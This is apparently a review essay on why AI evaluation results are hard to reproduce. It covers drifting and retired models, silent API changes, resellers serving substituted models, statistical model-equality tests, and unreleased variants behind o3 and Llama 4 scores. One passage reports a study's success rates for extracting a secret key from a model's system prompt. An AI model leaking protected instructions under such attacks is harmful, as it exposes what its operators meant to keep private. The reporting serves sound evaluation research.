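The June model was indeed answering "composite" almost every time. (The paper gives the share as 99.7%, but the two figures it adds come to 98.7%.) The March model got 70% of the composites right, which suggests some real skill. But Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of these end in an even digit or a 5. Calling those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as the March model. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors to rule out this shortcut.

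This doesn't prove that the March model took the shortcut. Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers and found the logic mostly sound, with some arithmetic mistakes. But a score of 84% on this test is weak evidence that the model could recognise primes, so the fall to 51% is weak evidence that OpenAI had damaged that ability.

Much of the fall also depended on the prompt's instruction to think step by step. The March GPT-4 followed it, in answers averaging 638 characters, while the June version did not and averaged four characters. When Chen and colleagues left the instruction out, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a drop of about 9 points instead of 33.

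The other tasks mostly fit Narayanan and Kapoor's reading. Declining to answer opinion surveys is by definition a matter of behaviour. The score on the medical exam, probably the closest of the tasks to a plain test of knowledge, fell by only 4.5 points on 340 questions, which could be chance. These results give no evidence of lost capability, but they don't rule it out. To do that, someone would have had to find prompts that brought the June model back to the March scores.

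Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that changed behaviour can harm users as much as lost capability when their prompts or programs stop working. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, OpenAI conceded in a 20 July blog update that performance might get worse on some tasks. It had not documented what it changed between the snapshots. In a comment on *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, Willison doubted that GPT-4 had deteriorated and thought the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here".

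In November 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, with training data up to April 2023. Most of the original model's data ended in September 2021, so a "GPT-4" that knew about events in 2022 without looking them up was almost certainly a different model from the one in the technical report.

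## Reproducing results on models that change or disappear

"Reproducing" a result can mean rerunning the same test on the same model to see whether the score comes out the same, which requires the original weights and configuration. It can also mean trying the test on other models to see whether the conclusion holds there, which doesn't require the original model. Or it can mean auditing the original claim by checking that the named model produced the published outputs and that the outputs support the conclusion. Auditors can sometimes do this without the model if the researchers kept its outputs.

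Michaelov and colleagues accept that a closed model is enough to show that something is possible, or to produce solutions that people can check for themselves. The validity of a mathematical proof, for example, doesn't depend on whether OpenAI ever names the model that found it. Claims about how a model generally behaves depend more on knowing which model was tested. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) splits such a claim into two parts: that some system had the property, and that the name in the report still refers to that system. The first part can remain true after the second stops being true, but then nobody can tell which system the claim is about.

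The main obstacles affect the three aims differently:

| Obstacle | Rerun the same test? | Try other models? | Audit the original claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider retires the model | No | Yes | Only from saved outputs |
| The provider changes the model or its configuration without notice | Only in appearance | Yes | Partly, since nobody knows which outputs came before the change |
| The paper doesn't identify the version | Only by guessing | Yes, but differences are hard to explain | The analysis, but not the model's identity |
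| A reseller serves a different model | Only through the same reseller, if it still exists | Yes | Only by comparing saved outputs with the official model's |

### Retirement

On 21 March 2023 jkronand (2023), a Twitter user, posted that OpenAI would stop supporting code-davinci-002 in five days, then corrected this to three. jkronand had been writing a tutorial that combined recent prompting methods to score highly on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and said that all the papers in that field over the past year or so had used code-davinci-002. OpenAI then said it would keep the model available through its Researcher Access Program, so only approved researchers could still rerun those tests. The model was also valuable to anyone studying OpenAI's post-training, because it was the base of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

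jkronand thought text-davinci-003 was probably a close replacement. It would do for checking whether a prompting method works on another model, but not for a rerun, because it had been through RLHF. OpenAI later withdrew it too. One commenter in the thread saw a legitimate concern about archiving, but warned against investing too much in the behaviour of particular models when the best model keeps changing. That is a fair point about prompting methods, which are only useful if they carry over to new models. It is a poor answer for a safety claim, which is about a particular model.

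Models can be retired within three months of being tested. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, measured several models between 30 May and 11 June 2026 and tried to reach them again on 17 August. Ten of the fifteen models named in the study were no longer available. That figure slightly overstates the loss, because five of the fifteen were only possible substitutes. Four of the eight models in the main results were unavailable.

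These were open models on a single commercial hosting service, so copies of the weights may well survive elsewhere even though the endpoint is gone. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of how models drift during long coding sessions, had a similar problem when the hosting company Together AI retired its DeepSeek-V3 endpoint. The team continued with the same checkpoint on another service, OpenRouter. With a closed model, the developer decides whether any copy remains available.

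Sarkar asked each model several times to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, then ranked the models by how consistently they answered. Sarkar later audited the ranking from 293 saved outputs, without using the models again, and found that most of it was unreliable. The last-placed model stayed last in 99% of statistical resamples, but each of the top two kept its place in only 68%. Switching to an equally reasonable rule for merging repeated measurements changed four of the eight rows.

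An earlier version of the study described DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models as inaccessible. Sarkar later suspected that a 60-second timeout in the study's own software was the cause, but the service had already retired the models, and the saved outputs weren't enough to tell. Sarkar withdrew the claim without establishing the cause.

### Silent change

A request to a retired model returns an error, which alerts the researcher. If a provider changes the model behind a name, the test still runs and gives a score, and the researcher may not notice that the score came from a different model.

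Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, gave GPT models the same prompts repeatedly over 18 months. The task was to predict a material's bandgap, the energy an electron needs to move freely through it, from its chemical formula. They report the largest departure of each model's error from its own average:

| Model | Average error (electronvolts) | Largest departure |
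|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT | 0.84 | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% |

They attribute the GPT-4o figure to an endpoint change on 20 November 2024, which they call "a single undocumented API update". But OpenAI released the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-11-20 that day, and they cite OpenAI's own page on GPT-4o's snapshots as their source for the change.

It's also unclear why the release should have affected them, since the alias "gpt-4o" apparently never moved to that snapshot. The researchers may have moved to the new snapshot themselves, used the ChatGPT alias, or misdated the alias switch of 2 October. The main text calls the model only "GPT-4o", so a reader can't tell which of these happened. Something evidently changed, but the evidence for a silent update is weaker than it first appears. The smaller variations in the other models could come from updates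 or from ordinary randomness, as Venugopal and colleagues acknowledge.

OpenAI's API returns a field called system_fingerprint, which identifies the configuration behind an answer. Ristea and Mavroudis analysed 69,600 observations of this field, covering six model names over two months. They concluded that none of the six, including the dated snapshots, was stable enough to tie a claim to one configuration. A rerun on the same snapshot can therefore use a different configuration, though not necessarily different weights, because a configuration also includes hardware and serving software.

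Unannounced changes to a model can also make a high-stakes audit fail. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and regulators in Europe and the United States acted. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

### Ambiguous reporting

Researchers cause some of the trouble themselves. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked 72 papers on language models and security, from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, for nine pitfalls, with two reviewers for each paper. The most common was "model ambiguity", which means that a paper gives too little detail to identify the model, for example by leaving out the snapshot. It was fully present in 53 papers (73.6%) and partly present in another nine, and none of the papers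 discussed it.

Evertz and colleagues tested how much the exact model matters by rebuilding a published method for detecting hateful tweets. The original paper had said only that the method used GPT-4. The rebuilt method found 82% of the hateful tweets with gpt-4-0613, 41% with gpt-4-0125-preview, and 62% with gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Evertz and colleagues describe these as three GPT-4 snapshots, but GPT-4.1 is a different model, and another of their tables lists gpt-4-0125-preview under GPT-4 Turbo. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how badly a reader could go wrong by interpreting "GPT-4" loosely than of how much snapshots of one model differ.

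In their other experiment, a cleaner comparison, they put a secret key in a model's system prompt and made 1,000 attempts to extract it. Attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on the next. For the two snapshots of GPT-4, the rates were 9.6% and 8.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. A reader of the original paper therefore can't tell whether the missing date makes a large difference or almost none.

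Ambiguity about which model was tested also makes it harder to learn from repeating a study on other models. If another model gives a different answer, the reader can't say how that model differs from the original. Even so, Evertz and colleagues found that 34 of the 72 papers at least partly, or probably, extended findings from the models tested to others without enough evidence.

Some recent papers do better. *ContextEcho* lists each API identifier with the dates the team used it. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of the advice models give, records the alias "gpt-4o" and the time of each call, but not the snapshot that answered. A reader would have to work out the snapshot from OpenAI's alias history, but OpenAI's changelog omits at least one switch of that alias. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that only two of nine API providers publish a central list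 of which snapshot each alias points to. Their paper wrongly describes claude-sonnet-4-6, a fixed snapshot, as an alias.

### Resellers

A paper may name an exact snapshot when its experiments used a different model. Official APIs are expensive and unavailable in some countries, including China, so some researchers use unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 of these "shadow APIs" in 187 research papers, 116 of which had been accepted at peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

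Zhang and colleagues tested eight models through each of three resellers. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 failed a check of the model's identity and three more behaved quite differently from the official model. The check compared each endpoint's answers with those of known models, so a match with a different model is evidence of substitution, but not proof. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the three resellers can't represent the other 14. Still, a result obtained through any of the 17 now needs a check that readers can't easily make, and four of the services have already shut down.

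### How to test whether two endpoints serve the same model

An outsider who can't see the weights can still compare outputs. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two different answers prove nothing. The question is whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test:

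1. The tester chooses some prompts. For their main task, Gao and colleagues took 25 short excerpts from Wikipedia in five languages and asked for a continuation of up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. The tester collects about ten answers per prompt from a reference and ten from the API in question. The reference can be published weights, or the same API at an earlier date.
3. A program measures how similar the answers are. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same character or token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average similarity within the API's set, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero.
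4. The program shuffles the two sets together, splits them at random and recalculates the MMD, many times over. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one. (The tester can instead simulate this by drawing both sets from the reference.) A p-value below a threshold chosen in advance counts as a difference. Gao and colleagues used 0.05 in simulations and 0.01 on real services.

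In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting watermarked outputs or quantized weights (weights stored at lower precision to save money). It always detected when one model replaced another, except for some swaps within the Llama family, which it detected about three-quarters of the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Meta publishes the weights, so they had a good reference. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from the weights at both full and 16-bit precision, and they flagged 11. Chance alone would have produced fewer than one. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One Perplexity endpoint was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints all passed. None of the companies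 saw the results before publication.)

The test can flag that outputs differ, but it can't identify whether the cause is quantization, fine-tuning or a badly implemented setting. It also misses some changes, especially small ones such as 16-bit rounding, so a pass doesn't prove that the model is the same.

Several methods from 2026 address the test's weaknesses. The test needs too many queries for constant monitoring, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses inputs for which a model's likeliest next words are almost equally probable, because a tiny change in the model is likely to show there. This matches the accuracy of methods with more access to the model, at one-thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that sees only outputs. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions that its developers considered economically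 relevant and raised no false alarms in 16 controls, though a method with a 10% false alarm rate could easily raise none in so few controls. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the case where a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. Such partial substitution adds a few answers that look very unlikely for the advertised model, whereas an honest change of settings shifts all the answers somewhat.

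Testers may also face legal restrictions. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking, or restrict competitive use in ways that may discourage benchmarking.

### No reference, no identification

All these tests compare an endpoint with something the tester already has, so they can't identify a model that only its developer has. *DistDNA* (2026) describes a method that matches a model's answers against a gallery of known models, and warns that false attribution is especially likely when the true model isn't in the gallery. Many unreleased models are missing from such galleries. An outsider can't show that a chatbot runs a particular internal checkpoint without answers known to come from that checkpoint.

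In June 2026, some users claimed that they had selected GPT-5.5 but were served GPT-5.6. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The users could have tested whether the model's outputs had changed by comparing them with saved answers from GPT-5.5. To show that the new outputs came from GPT-5.6, they would also have needed answers known to come from GPT-5.6 under the same system prompt and settings, because a new configuration of GPT-5.5 could also have changed the outputs.

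### Dated snapshots

Requesting a dated snapshot is the easiest remedy, and it prevents the most common problem, in which the provider points an alias to a different snapshot during or after a study. The provider can still retire the dated snapshot, and the system_fingerprint data show that its configuration can also change.

Researchers who use a dated snapshot still rely on the provider's word that the model has not changed. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, took about as much care as an outsider can. The study used two dated snapshots, gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 and gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, and sent all 320 requests within about eight minutes, which left little time for an update. Panossian also registered the analysis in advance and published the outputs with digital fingerprints that would reveal any later alteration of the data. A reader can audit almost everything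 that happened after the answers arrived, but no record on the researcher's side can prove which weights produced them. Sarkar makes the same point about the 2026 self-audit, where a silent revision under an unchanged name would have looked just like a model that answers inconsistently.

Providers could close this gap, but Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine they examined publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one in its safety documents. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a cryptographic solution. The provider would commit publicly to a configuration, including weights and hidden prompts, and attach to each answer a proof that this configuration generated it. Anyone could check the proof on an ordinary computer without learning the weights. The scheme would still need the provider's cooperation, and it would help readers of a safety report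 only if the report named the same commitment.

### Open weights

Open weights are a stronger remedy. A researcher who downloads a model can keep it, run it without hidden prompts or filters, and give it to a critic if the licence allows. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that open weights are enough for evaluating and comparing models. They think closed models can support such work only in principle, if providers fix the versioning and configuration problems. They also think closed models can't support research on a model's internal mechanisms.

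The name of an open model isn't enough to reproduce a result. Microsoft updated Phi-3 Mini under its existing name in June 2024, though it published scores for both versions and the earlier files remain in the repository's history. Quantization and software also affect results. When Evertz and colleagues ran their secret-key test on 8-bit versions of CodeLlama 7B, attacks succeeded 14% of the time on the version from Ollama and 63% on the one from TheBloke, another distributor. Attacks on the unquantized versions succeeded 18% and 19% of the time.

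Size also limits the usefulness of open weights. Most people can't run a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B themselves, so they rent access from a hosting company and again can't be sure what the endpoint serves. They are still better off than with a closed model, because the published weights give them a reference to test it against. Open weights also don't help verify a finding about a closed model. Repeating a GPT-4o experiment on Llama can only show whether the finding extends to another model.

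### What to record

Evertz and colleagues recommend reporting the exact version identifier, the means of access and the date for a closed model, and the repository, the commit hash (a code that identifies one version of the files) and the quantization level for an open one. Michaelov and colleagues also recommend reporting the hardware and software, and keeping a copy of the weights. If the API returns the name of the snapshot it used, researchers should save that as well as the name they requested.

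Sarkar's experience suggests treating the raw outputs as the main product of a study, since they may soon be all that remains of the model. Researchers could also save a reference sample of the model's answers, to test later whether they are still using the same model. With Gao and colleagues' design, ten answers to each of 25 fixed prompts would often be enough, and collecting them would cost less than a dollar on many models.

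## December 2024 to April 2025: o3 and Llama 4 scored in versions the public did not get

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with scores far above those of earlier models, then released a different model under that name in April 2025. Researchers can save a model's answers only if they have access to it, and very few people outside OpenAI ever had access to the December version. Earlier in April, Meta launched its Llama 4 models with a leaderboard score from a version that people couldn't download.

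### Two models called o3

o3 is a reasoning model, which means that OpenAI trained it to work through a problem at length before answering. Its most striking result was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles from the nonprofit ARC Prize. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. People find most of them easy, but GPT-4o scored only 5%.

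ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes two runs of o3 on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize keeps private. The model scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI chose both settings and disclosed that it had trained this o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it couldn't say how much the training had helped.

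In February 2025 OpenAI said it would fold o3 into GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. It reversed this on 4 April, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had managed to "really improve on what we previewed for o3", as Voice of Nigeria's *OpenAI to Launch o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Amid Strategy Shift* (2025) reports. The release followed on 16 April. On ARC-AGI-1, the new o3 did considerably worse than the old one:

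| Model and setting | Score on the 100 private puzzles | Published |
|---|---|---|
| December o3, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | December 2024 |
| December o3, 6 samples | 75.7% | December 2024 |
| Released o3, high reasoning effort | 60.8% | Mid-2025 |
| Released o3, medium | 53% | April 2025 |
| Released o3, low | 41% | April 2025 |

The April figures come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At medium effort, o3 returned 93 of the 100 answers, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. At high effort it returned 37, of which 82% were correct. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because too many answers were missing. It also warned that the 82% probably overstated the model's ability, since the answers that came back first were more often correct. Quoted alone, the 82% would make the April o3 look about as good as the December one.

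OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was not the one it had tested. ARC Prize, which now calls the December version "o3-preview", published five differences:

1. The released o3 is a different model.
2. The December o3 handled only text, while the released one also accepts images.
3. OpenAI does not offer users the amount of computation that the December o3 had.
4. OpenAI trained the December o3 on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It didn't train the released o3 on them directly, though that model had probably seen some of them, since they are public.
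5. OpenAI fine-tuned the released o3 for chat and other products.

The third difference is in how the model was configured and the others are in the model itself, so the scores come from two different models run in different configurations. Altman may still have been right that the new o3 was better in many ways, because a model can gain the ability to take images as input and become much cheaper while getting worse at one set of puzzles.

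More computation alone would probably not have closed the gap. In ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, o3-pro, a more expensive version of the released model, scored 59.3% at high effort. It did no better than the ordinary o3 and cost eight times as much per puzzle. But even o3-pro used much less computation than the December runs, so this is only weak evidence. Only OpenAI could settle the question, by running the December model in the released model's configuration.

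The cost of the December runs is uncertain because OpenAI never sold that model, so ARC Prize had to estimate the cost from another model's price. At o1-pro's price, the six-sample run cost about $200 per puzzle. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to o3-pro's price, which lowered the estimate to $26. The run had qualified for first place on a leaderboard with a $10,000 limit, but at $200 per puzzle, 100 puzzles would have cost $20,000.

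### 25% or 10% on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of them, when rival models were solving about 2%. Mark Chen, who led OpenAI's research, said on the launch livestream that OpenAI got this result with "aggressive test-time compute settings" (test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering), according to *Nobody's Perfect*. On 18 April 2025, two days after o3's release, Epoch published its own result for the model, about 10%.

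Epoch suggested three explanations: a better scaffold at OpenAI, more computation, or a different selection of problems. The change of model is a fourth.

| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 | Did it differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prerelease o3 | Released o3 | Almost certainly, given what OpenAI told ARC Prize |
| Computation | "Aggressive" settings | Settings open to the public | Yes, by an unknown amount |
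| Scaffold | Not disclosed | Epoch's own | Probably |
| Problems | Perhaps the 180 in the November 2024 version | 290 | Probably |

Nobody outside OpenAI can divide the 15-point gap among these four, but the last one, the choice of problems, can't explain the whole gap if the 290 problems include all 180 older ones, as is likely. A score of 10% on 290 problems is about 29 solved. Even if all 29 were older problems, the released o3 would have solved only about 16% of the 180, still below the higher score of about 25%.

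OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, according to *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, BusinessGhana's repost of a TechCrunch report. If that score came from an ordinary configuration, the two versions of o3 may have been about equally good at these problems, and most of the gap would have come from computation and the scaffold. OpenAI didn't explain the two scores well enough to confirm this.

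There was a similar gap for a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported that o3-mini at high effort solved 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt with a Python tool, while Epoch measured 11%. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, discussed both cases in a comment on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, and was fairly sure that the public could not get the higher performance from o3-mini. The reasoning OpenAI had shared from its high-scoring run was extremely long, and the model often caught its own mistakes and backtracked. This suggests that extra computation can roughly triple a FrontierMath score, though OpenAI may also have used a different internal version of o3-mini.

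Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and had the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Only OpenAI had the solutions, which matters when comparing its 25% with a competitor's 2%, although having them is not evidence of training on them.

*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) advised readers of such results to check the version numbers. This is normally good advice, but readers could not follow it for the December o3, which had no version number.

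### Guessing which base model was behind each name

OpenAI did not say whether the two o3s came from the same base model. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, tried to work this out from public information. Its *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes OpenAI's products as modifications of a few base models, though the company keeps secret which product came from which. The group's best guess is that OpenAI made the December o3 from GPT-4o, as it had o1, and found it too expensive to sell. In this account, OpenAI then gave reasoning training to the newer and cheaper GPT-4.1 and reused the name o3 for the result, and o4-mini came from GPT-4.1-mini.

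The project relied on two clues, knowledge cutoff and price. Post-training probably can't change a model's knowledge cutoff, so a reasoning model is unlikely to come from a base model with a different one. Models that cost about the same to use are probably about the same size.

The cutoff is more useful for ruling out a parent model than for identifying one, because two base models can have the same cutoff. A developer can also continue pretraining an old base model on newer text, and whether the result counts as a new base model depends on the definition. Prices are weaker evidence because they include a profit margin. The project suspected that OpenAI had marked up GPT-4.5 to discourage people from using it.

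The price clue doesn't work for the December o3, because OpenAI never sold it. *What is o3's base model?*, a LessWrong post, reached the same conclusion about that model from the cutoff of o3-mini, which was in late 2023, as were the cutoffs of GPT-4o and o1. But the small models may have small base models of their own, in which case o3-mini's cutoff is weak evidence about o3.

Kourabi and Patel (2026) give a conflicting account of the released model in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, where they write that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for all its recent flagships.

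| Model | Base model, according to the AI Futures Project | According to Kourabi and Patel |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| o3, December 2024 | GPT-4o, possibly a newer version | GPT-4o, if they mean both o3s |
| o3, April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4.5 or one of similar size (a forecast) | GPT-4o |

The two accounts of the released o3 could both be true if GPT-4.1 is an updated GPT-4o. If Kourabi and Patel are right, the AI Futures Project's forecast for GPT-5 was wrong, though the project had considered it only slightly more likely than the alternatives. The project was open about its uncertainty and also considered that the December o3 might have come from GPT-4.5. Its account is a sensible guess, and the part about the December o3 has the least evidence.

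### The Maverick on the leaderboard

Meta announced Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, with two open-weight models, Scout and Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. It also reported that Behemoth, a larger model still in training, beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics benchmarks, so those results come from an unfinished checkpoint.

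LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena and now Arena, ranks models by votes from its visitors. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores using a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for the strength of each opponent. A model with a 100-point lead over another would win about 64% of the votes between them.

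The score put Maverick in second place, but it came from Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a different model from the Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct that people could download. After users complained, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. In them, the model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

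LMArena then tested the downloadable Maverick, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It was behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 30-place fall may be less serious than it sounds, because many models on the leaderboard have nearly the same score. Part of the experimental version's success also came from the length and formatting of its answers. It fell from second to fifth under LMArena's "style control", which adjusts for both.

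*Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, reports that Meta told The Verge it experiments with many versions. The article also points out that LMArena did not forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". Like OpenAI's side note on InstructGPT, the label was accurate but left out the most important fact, which was that Meta had tuned the model for LMArena's voters.

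Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test sets, and attributed their uneven quality to online services that were still adjusting their software. Some early scores were too low for reasons unrelated to the model. The testing company Artificial Analysis raised Scout's index from 36 to 43 after it began accepting answers in a format it had marked wrong. But Al-Dahle's denial did not address the separate accusation that Meta had advertised one model with another's score, which it could have done without training on test sets.

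In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. Meta had acknowledged using only one experimental version on one leaderboard. LeCun was senior enough to have known, but he had also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. It is unclear whether he was describing something he had seen or something he had heard about. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that "the company later admitted" using specialised, unreleased versions. If this refers to LeCun's interview, it attributes one departing employee's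 remark to the company.

*The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of what is publicly known about these models, treats the 1417 score as a marketing claim and separates it from the benchmark results in Meta's model cards. It advises researchers to name the exact version they tested and provides a list of identifiers, which does not include the experimental Maverick.

### Twenty-seven private variants

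The experimental Maverick was one of many unreleased variants tested on LMArena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million LMArena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find models that companies were testing privately, they also collected 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and recorded what the anonymous models said when asked about their identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on LMArena's separate leaderboard for image tasks, bringing Meta's total to 43. Models can be wrong about who made them, so these counts are estimates, but LMArena didn't dispute them in its published reply.

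Singh and colleagues object that a provider could test many variants, publish the best score and withdraw the rest. To try this on a small scale, they submitted the same checkpoint of the Aya-Vision-8B model twice, without telling LMArena that the two were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

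"The Leaderboard Illusion" also argues that private testing gives a company more of the public's prompts to train on. The researchers received 5.9% of the prompts with one variant on the site and 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment, they increased the share of LMArena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that this doesn't show how much the model would gain on the real leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as the judge.

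Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, or at its research lab. They disclose this and explain that they began the study after noticing that LMArena was showing one of their models less often than competitors' models.

LMArena first replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison was disappointed that this didn't address the problem of choosing the best of dozens of variants. LMArena addressed it in a longer reply, *Our response*, writing that any provider may test as many variants as its capacity allows, under a policy LMArena has published since March 2024. It had helped Cohere test nine models before release in 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. LMArena also pointed out that the scores of the two identical checkpoints were well within each other's margins of error.

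The same reply claims that LMArena has always published results only for publicly available models. This is hard to accept, because the experimental Maverick had been in second place on LMArena's leaderboard a few weeks earlier. LMArena's policy, as updated in September, limits the leaderboard to generally available models (LMArena, 2025).

### How much is the best of 27 worth?

If a company submits 27 equally good variants of a model, their measured scores will still differ because each variant meets different prompts, opponents and voters. If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the highest of the 27 scores will be about 2σ above the variants' true score on average.

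The margins of error for Aya-Vision-8B were about 20 points either way, which implies a σ of about 10 if they were 95% intervals. LMArena's own simulation of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each found a gain of about 11 points for the best one, which implies a smaller σ of about 5.

| Equally good variants | Average error of the best score | If σ = 5 | If σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
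| 2 | 0.56σ | 3 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 8 points | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 10 points | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 11 points | 22 points |

Luck alone can thus add perhaps 10 to 20 points to the top score of a company with 27 variants. That can move a model up several places where scores are close, but it can't lift a mediocre model to second place. The 17-point gap between the identical checkpoints is also unsurprising, since two measurements of the same model, each with a standard deviation of 10, differ by 11 points on average.

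Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from their simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, though more variants should give a larger gain. By the table's method, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second, several times what measurement error seems to produce. LMArena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen the variation arbitrarily. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it added that the simulation confuses measurement error with real differences in quality between variants.

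The error does fade as new people vote, as LMArena also argued, but more slowly than its reply implies. The new votes are unbiased, but the old ones still count if the score combines both. A model chosen on 3,000 votes with a 10-point error would still have an error of about 6 points after 2,000 new votes, and would need about 27,000 to reduce it to 1 point. LMArena proposed to label models "provisional" if their companies had tested more than 10 variants at once, and to remove the label after 2,000 new votes.

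Suppose instead that the 27 variants differ in quality, with true scores that have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that σ is 10. The best measured score will then be about 45 points above the average variant's true score, and about 36 of those points will reflect a real advantage in quality. LMArena reasonably regards this as a benchmark working as intended, since the company has found a better model and the public gets to use it.

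But this defence works only if the company releases the variant that won. If it releases an average variant and advertises the winner's score, users get none of the 45 points. The numbers are only an illustration, but Meta did something similar with Maverick. The experimental version's emoticons and long answers show that it was a different model from the one people downloaded, not the same model with a lucky score.

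### Scores that did match

Epoch AI also checked whether developers generally report higher scores than their released models achieve. It compared the scores that eight developers reported for one leading model each on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, with the scores Epoch AI measured itself.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch's measurement | Epoch's standard error |
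|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87% | 2.0 |
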